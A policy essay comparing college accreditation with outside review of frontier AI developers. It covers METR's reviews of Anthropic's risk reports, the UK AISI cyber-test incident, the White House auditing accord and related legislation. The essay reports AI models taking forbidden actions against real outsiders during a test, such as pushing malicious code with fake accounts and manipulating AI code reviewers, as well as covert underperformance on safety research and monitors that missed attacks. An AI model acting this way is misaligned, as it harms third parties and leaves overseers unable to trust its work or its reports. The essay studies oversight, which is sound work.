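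Most people agree that accreditors shouldn't make colleges break the law, but they disagree about who should decide what the law requires. Courts can take years to rule on whether a diversity policy is legal, but the department can act on its own view whenever an accreditor applies to renew its recognition. The draft also doesn't define what it means to "appropriately prioritize" intellectual diversity, so officials could find almost any accreditor's approach inadequate. Two administrations had already reached opposite conclusions about ACICS, partly because the guidelines were vague.

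One useful restraint in the draft bars the department from favouring one recognised accreditor over another or discouraging colleges from changing accreditors. But this protects only recognised accreditors, and other provisions make recognition less secure. Accreditors would have no entitlement to keep their recognition, and they would have 45 days to answer a department inquiry instead of 90. In the negotiations, the department predicted that with competition "any hesitation to derecognize agencies disappears." Losing that hesitation would help the department remove another accreditor like ACICS, but it would also make a threat against an accreditor that displeased the administration more credible. The rule has not yet taken effect, so nobody can know whether officials will use it to threaten accreditors.

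### Who should recognise AI assessors

A government that recognised AI assessors could use the same power to influence what AI models say about politics by adding a vague criterion about viewpoints. Legislators should therefore write the criteria for recognition into law and limit them to competence, independence and the quality of past assessments. A board should apply these criteria, and its members should serve fixed terms and be appointed by several different bodies. An assessor that loses recognition should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to a court. Developers should not appoint any of the board's members, or the board could end up like ACICS's commission.

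There should be several recognised assessors, so that the board can drop a bad one without halting all reviews. For compulsory reviews, the board, not the developer, should assign the assessor and change it from time to time. A developer could object if an assessor had a conflict of interest, and it could hire other assessors for extra reviews. If a law lets developers choose, it should stop them from switching while a serious finding is unresolved, and any new assessor should receive the old one's complete file.

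## Safety reports by AI developers and the outsiders who check them

Frontier AI developers have no accreditor, so each developer usually decides which outsiders may check its safety reports, what evidence they see and how much of it they may publish. Most of the detailed examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are probably more open than average. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first in risk assessment, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

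### What the developers write

A system card is a report on one model, which the developer normally publishes when it releases the model. It gives the results of tests of the model's capabilities, safeguards and behavior.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it covers all its models over several months and argues for an overall level of risk. These resemble a college's self-study more than system cards do. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that do not act as their developers intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

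A company gains little by admitting such a gap, so the admission is evidence that the report is honest. But Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so anyone who relied on its assurances in the meantime was trusting a misinformed company.

The developer also chooses which risks to cover. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats. The company had reasoned that cyberattacks were not catastrophic enough on their own. Yet most of the known incidents with its models that summer happened during cyber testing.

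OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review at each step as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. The reviewers' independence is less clear. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting its rules since August 2026, but if safety cases follow a similar path, colleagues of the people who wrote them will be the first to review them.

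### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's reports more often than anyone else. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dealt with sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two later reviews dealt with automated R&D, the danger that AI speeds up research, including AI research, faster than people can manage.

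| Date | What METR reviewed | What Anthropic let METR see | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | The evidence was generally clear, but some places needed more analysis |
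| May 2026 | Automated R&D section of the February risk report | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D section of the August risk report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |

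METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic despite depending on it for access. The reviews also led to revisions. In March, METR assessed the February version of the sabotage report and then a newer draft, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the draft. In May, it expected similar changes to the risk report. A college similarly responds to a peer team's preliminary findings.

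Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied considerably. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR did a short check under an unpaid agreement. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one employee, and had access to the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, however, readers could not have known about it. A college, by contrast, cannot stop its peer team's report from reaching the accrediting commission.

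The terms of outside review had improved by November. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR could tell readers whether a removal affected its findings. METR had obtained even better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers. None of them had the right to approve the text. But METR warned that it had not designed that project to provide robust accountability.

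The November review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is respectable, since faster competitors would worsen the risk under study. But outsiders, who previously had to trust Anthropic, must now trust METR for much of its conclusion.

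METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than its review. She read the study and Anthropic's safety framework and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

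No commission had to settle METR's disagreement, so METR could only publish it. The closest equivalent inside Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's board. Mowshowitz notes that the trust may request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so in August.

METR avoids one weakness of the accreditors because it does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on developers for access, which they can withdraw as easily as a client can stop paying.

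### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

AI developers have reviewed their peers' models at least once. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models, with each company relaxing some of its safeguards for the tests, and both published their results in August. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more errors.

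Both companies published findings that embarrassed the other, and both admitted that a rival did better on something. That is some evidence against the fear that peers will go easy on each other. But the stakes were low, because there was no standard to fail and nobody had to vote on the results. The tests also covered only publicly available models. The exercise had no equivalent of a campus visit, since neither company examined the other's security, internal decisions or unreleased models. A developer has the most reason to hide these from a competitor, so peer review may work for assessing finished products but not the companies that make them.

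### Two accounts of one cyber test

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. AISI disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*.

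Some models went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI did 122 runs across seven models and found 19 forbidden actions in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst run, after failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It also used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and nobody approved it. AISI found no real-world harm.

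AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI's was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Unusually, AISI, the outsider, held the records, and Anthropic had to ask for them. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted copies. The two teams discussed their findings, but each ran its own analysis. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did better. This account of Anthropic's findings relies on XenoSpectrum's reporting.

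| Account | What it added |
|---|---|
| AISI | When researchers replayed the worst run and added 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts |
| AISI | Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm a real person |
| AISI | In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent |
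| Anthropic | In the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 broke the rules, it repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password (six runs) and tried to manipulate AI code reviewers (five runs) |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account |
| Anthropic | The case was about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library |

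AISI's report concentrates on the single worst run, so anyone who read only the report would underestimate how varied the misconduct was. But AISI's experiments make it hard to treat the attack as an honest misunderstanding. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for this belief, all of which favoured continuing the task, and called the pattern "motivated reasoning". For instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers keep such a file.

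In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, and that these actions "impacted real people and organizations". Anthropic suggests that better training may be one reason its newer models attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models also recognised far more often that someone was testing their behaviour, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of the runs.

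AISI's caution seems right, since nobody has distinguished between the two explanations. Anthropic is better placed to try, because it knows how it trained the models and AISI does not. But Anthropic would also benefit if the explanation were better training.

AISI was not a neutral outsider either, since it had set up the test that went wrong. The instructions for some of its challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. AISI disclosed the error but limited its October analysis to the models' conduct, leaving the test's design to other publications. Anthropic likewise wrote its assessment to explain what Mythos 5 did. AISI is now giving the transcripts to METR, which had no part in the test, for an independent review.

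AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security, and it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A pause after such an incident is reasonable, and AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 by October. But a developer can evidently delay outside testing until after release, while a college cannot put off its peer team's review until after the accreditation decision.

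### Problems the developers had not noticed

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published a report against its own interest, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it helped with some safety research, without disclosing that its work was worse. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16 percent when it was to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

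OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work and argued that openly refusing would often have been right. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but could not identify the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If staff had not become suspicious, an honest safety report could have left it out, much as an honest self-study at Chapel Hill could have left out the false classes. Developers also use AI for a growing share of their safety research. A model that does this work badly could weaken the evidence in the next safety report without the report's writers knowing.

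An outside test might not have helped. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and confirmed none, though some models refused tasks. That study preceded GPT-6 Astra, and a clean result for one model is weak evidence about its successors.

Anthropic has had similar trouble finding its own incidents. In July 2026 it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

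Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing for a review, before METR had examined the transcripts. Accreditors claim that self-study likewise helps institutions find problems before outside reviewers do.

Automated monitors may not fill the gap. Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed one of these incidents because the model's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

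### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Staff can tell outside assessors what a report omits, provided that they can do so safely. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

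The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These statements do not show who is right. A company has good reasons to control how confidential material is shared outside it, and a careless disclosure could be a breach even if the assessor is trustworthy. Managers could also use the same policy as a pretext to punish someone who told an assessor too much. Either way, other employees may now hesitate before answering METR's questions, and an assessor cannot easily tell when an employee is holding back.

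Clear permission in advance would reduce the problem. Anthropic, for example, agreed that its employees could share confidential information for METR's investigation of Anthropic's cyber incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and also covers transcripts from before or after the incidents. An employee who stayed within those terms would be much harder to accuse of breaching confidentiality.

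### How informative the reports have been

One way to judge a safety report is to compare it with what outsiders later find. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and better than that of other developers' models. AISI's 100 scenarios produced very different results for one kind of misconduct. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for Opus 4.8 and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

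The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because AISI built its scenarios after the incident to look for this behaviour, while the card summarised many kinds of test. Opus 4.8 also ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher. The card did warn that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions". Even so, a reader of the card in June would not have expected the model to be so much worse than its predecessor at respecting the limits of a test.

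The developers' reports have been fairly informative about problems the developers had already found, but a poor guide to problems they had not looked for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published damaging facts that outsiders would probably not have discovered, such as the classifier gap and the covert underperformance. This judgement rests on a handful of known failures at two unusually open companies, and nobody knows how many other failures have not come to light.

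Outside reviews have corrected some conclusions and made the developers' reasoning easier to follow, but there is less evidence that the reviews changed what the companies did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described a pre-release test in which the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI released it anyway. The release may have been defensible, because AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, but no outside body was required to decide whether those filters were good enough.

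## Outside auditors for AI developers: the White House accord and rival proposals

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised President Donald Trump that they would bring in outside auditors to check their AI safety controls. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. The accord could bring outside review to developers that have so far allowed little of it, but it lets the companies choose the auditors and decide what the auditors may see. Several rival proposals would handle both matters differently.

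### What the six companies agreed to

The accord is only two pages long. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

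| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
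| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing their work. The board committee's deadline is less firm, as the White House said the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post.

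A company must also hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards, which it writes itself. An auditor who starts in December may have nothing to audit against. If the company asks the auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be checking its own work.

### Who chooses the auditors and what follows a bad finding

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. For example, an auditor might agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. The objection is right, although Desai runs a company that sells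 accredited assessments and would benefit from strict rules on who may do them.

The accord also did not settle what the auditors may see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It explains that it cannot publish all its safety information because some would help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can read the material and publish their conclusions.

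Many evaluators want firmer terms than a company's own policy. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared 11 days before the accord. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose how much access they had. They say developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. They also want developers to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

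Anthropic satisfies part of this list, since it uses several evaluators and METR will publish. Accenture is a more doubtful choice. The two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Anthropic's models, which looks like significant other business. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

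Suppose an auditor finds that a company's controls do not stop a model from breaking into outside systems. The internal team should fix the fault, and the board committee should make sure it does. But if the directors postpone the repair until after the next release, the accord gives the auditor nobody else to appeal to. The committee is the accord's closest equivalent to an accreditor's commission, yet it belongs to the company under review. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors.

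The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The vice president defended the approach at the signing, saying the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

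The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while a bill must pass Congress and then needs time to take effect. The accord also covers xAI, one of the developers with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. However, a quick start would achieve little if the companies choose undemanding auditors and keep the results private.

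### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out in much more detail what an auditor should do. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, led the work, with contributors from more than 25 organisations. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it protects its data, how it makes decisions about safety, and models that only its staff use. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

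Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so the plan grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at one system | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice; recommended as the minimum for frontier AI |
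| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's claims about its overall risks agree with a good deal of internal evidence | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and covers the full range of systems, procedures and risks | The claims hold with few untested assumptions, but the auditor cannot fully exclude deception | Not yet feasible |
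| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to detect deliberate deception | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

For example, a developer might claim that a filter screens every request to its model for attempts to get help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might send the model dangerous requests and count how many the filter stops, but would take the company's word that all customers have the same filter. An AAL-2 auditor could read the records and interview engineers, and might discover that one group of customers has had no filter for months. An AAL-3 auditor would look for every system that runs the model instead of starting from the company's list. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that nobody had altered the records or installed a better filter for the audit.

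An AAL-1 audit could easily miss a fault like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, was closer to AAL-2, though it covered only one kind of risk.

The levels measure how far readers can trust an audit, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is dangerous. Even an honest developer may have misunderstood its model. The plan partly addresses this by letting auditors devise their own tests and criteria instead of confirming the company's. This helps only if the tests are good, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

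### Objections to the auditing plan

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the problem that AI systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues expected this and propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. A new model or a serious incident would lead to another review, and software would monitor the parts of the system that change daily. This deals well with outdated reports but less well with outdated methods, because a test that no longer detects danger will miss it even if it is run every day.

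The plan acknowledges that audits may also become a box-ticking exercise, and it proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can bar them from the work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

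The plan is least convincing on how auditors are paid. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have the same reason to be lenient as accreditors that depend on colleges' fees. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for "urgently" exploring other ways to pay auditors, implicitly admitting that these safeguards may not be enough.

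Some of the plan's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work or influence from the plan. This is a reason to give people from outside the field a large say in the standards for auditors, though it does not make the contributors' proposals wrong.

### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, proposed a different incentive. Developers would volunteer for certification because it would protect them from some lawsuits. Ball, a policy researcher and contributor to the auditing plan, later worked on AI policy in the White House.

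1. A legislature authorises a government body to license private certifiers that are competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants certification applies to a certifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer against them every year.
3. While certified, the developer is not liable in tort (the law under which people sue for harm) when somebody else misuses its model.
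4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully or is grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw the certificate if the developer stops meeting the standards.
5. The government body reviews each certifier periodically and can revoke its licence, for example if it ignored a developer's violations.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to write software that empties a small company's bank account. The company could sue the criminal, if anyone can find them, but normally could not sue the developer for weak safeguards unless it proved that the developer had been reckless.

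Critics object to limiting liability in advance, because a developer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to be more careful than any written standard requires, and because victims need a defendant who can pay. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Ball replies that the courts are a poor way to make AI policy, because lawsuits are slow and unpredictable, and judges and juries who know little about the technology would set its safety standards one case at a time.

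That is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits alone, but it does not require complete protection for certified developers. A legislature could instead let a court treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, and the victim could try to rebut it.

The protection is also limited because it concerns claims over misuse by other people, so it would probably not extend to harm from a model acting on its own. For example, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the UK government's test without instructions from a criminal.

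Another objection is that certifiers would compete for clients by being lenient, as accreditors may when colleges can choose between them. Ball relies on the licence to prevent this. A certifier that loses its licence can no longer give its clients protection, so a careful developer should avoid one that looks likely to lose it. This would work if the government acted quickly, but federal officials took years to remove ACICS for good. Removing a certifier would also expose several powerful companies to lawsuits on the same day, so they would probably lobby hard to stop the removal.

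### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how the government would use that power.

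Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards for judging the developer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator delayed, the release would have to wait, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could go ahead.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not need licenses because they would work for the government. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

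Developers use their strongest models themselves before selling them, and sometimes never sell them, so a government that checks models only at release may act too late. Evaluators inside the company could see these models earlier. But government evaluators would need enough skill to understand what they see, and officials could use their position for political ends, as critics fear the Education Department will do with accreditors.

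In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill of Anthropic's own that the company had circulated in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill then before Congress and objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

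Requiring officials to go to court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But "imminent" danger is a hard standard to meet for AI, because the evidence often comes from tests of what a model could help a future criminal do. If evaluators also need no licence, a developer could answer the government's evidence with a favourable report from an evaluator that nobody has vetted.

### Outside review under existing law

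California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement before it passed. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

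New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach after amendments in 2026. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The obvious objection to both laws is that they let developers decide whether outsiders will check them. In the laws' defence, there were few qualified auditors in 2025 and no agreed standards for their work, so a compulsory audit might have had little value. Mandatory disclosure at least lets customers and legislators see which companies avoid outside review. California's law may yet achieve more, depending on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects their choices to affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

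The European Union goes further in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one.

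The second exception could become a loophole, because the developer conducts the search for an evaluator. To limit this risk, the code requires the developer to search early and tell the Commission if it finds none. Companies may also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that they comply with the Act. But the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint its own experts to test it, so it does not have to rely on the developer's evaluator. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

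### The schemes compared

The table asks the same five questions of every scheme. "Presumably" marks an inference from the design where the payment rule is not explicit.

| Scheme | Who pays? | Who votes or decides? | What evidence? | What penalty? | Who oversees the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's own board | Whatever the developer agrees to show | None in law | Nobody outside the company |
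| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Mostly the developer, until someone finds a better arrangement | The auditor gives an opinion, and customers, insurers and government buyers decide what to do about it | Internal records, models and interviews, depending on the level | Lost sales or insurance | A nonprofit whose standards the government approves |
| Ball's plan | Presumably the developer | A private certifier | A yearly audit against the certifier's standards | Loss of the certificate and of protection from lawsuits | The government body that licenses certifiers |
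| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Presumably taxpayers | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations under the regulator; in the SAFE AI Act, also what government evaluators see inside the company | A block on the model; in the SAFE AI Act, also liability and limits on capability growth | Congress and the courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Presumably the developer | A court, if the government wants to block a model | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A court order | No licensing body for evaluators |
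| California and New York | The developer, if it hires an evaluator | State officials, who must go to court for a penalty | The developer's own disclosures and incident reports | Fines | The courts and the state legislature |
| European Union | The developer, for its outside evaluators | The European Commission | The developer's reports, outside evaluations and the Commission's own tests | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal of a model | The EU's Court of Justice |

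The private and government schemes are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest, because the private ones mostly deal with how to obtain good evidence and the government ones with who may act on it. A regulator that had to approve a model under the MONITOR Act could ask for an AAL-2 audit and make its own decision after reading the report. Ball's certifiers could use the assurance levels to state how much they had checked.

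The accord would also fit into such a system, but only as its first stage, because it gives auditors access to the companies without giving anyone outside the power to act on what they find. Even the European Union, which has that power, lets developers choose the evaluators who produce much of the evidence. The SAFE AI Act is the clearest exception, because its evaluators would work for the government and developers could not replace them with more agreeable ones.

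## How AI developers differ from colleges

College accreditation developed among thousands of institutions that change slowly, have few trade secrets and mostly depend on federal student aid. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they guard their methods from one another. Their products change within months, and the worst harm they might do has not happened yet.

### A handful of rivals

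An accreditor can recruit a peer team for Harlow from hundreds of colleges that do not compete with Harlow for students. In March 2026 a White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If five developers reviewed each other, every reviewer would work for a direct competitor of the company under review, and that company might soon review the reviewer's employer. The developers could easily trade favours or retaliate.

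Nuclear power is a good test of whether peer review can work in a small industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hold one another to high safety standards. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a talk by a former head of INPO, explains how the institute works. INPO had 26 members at the time of the talk.

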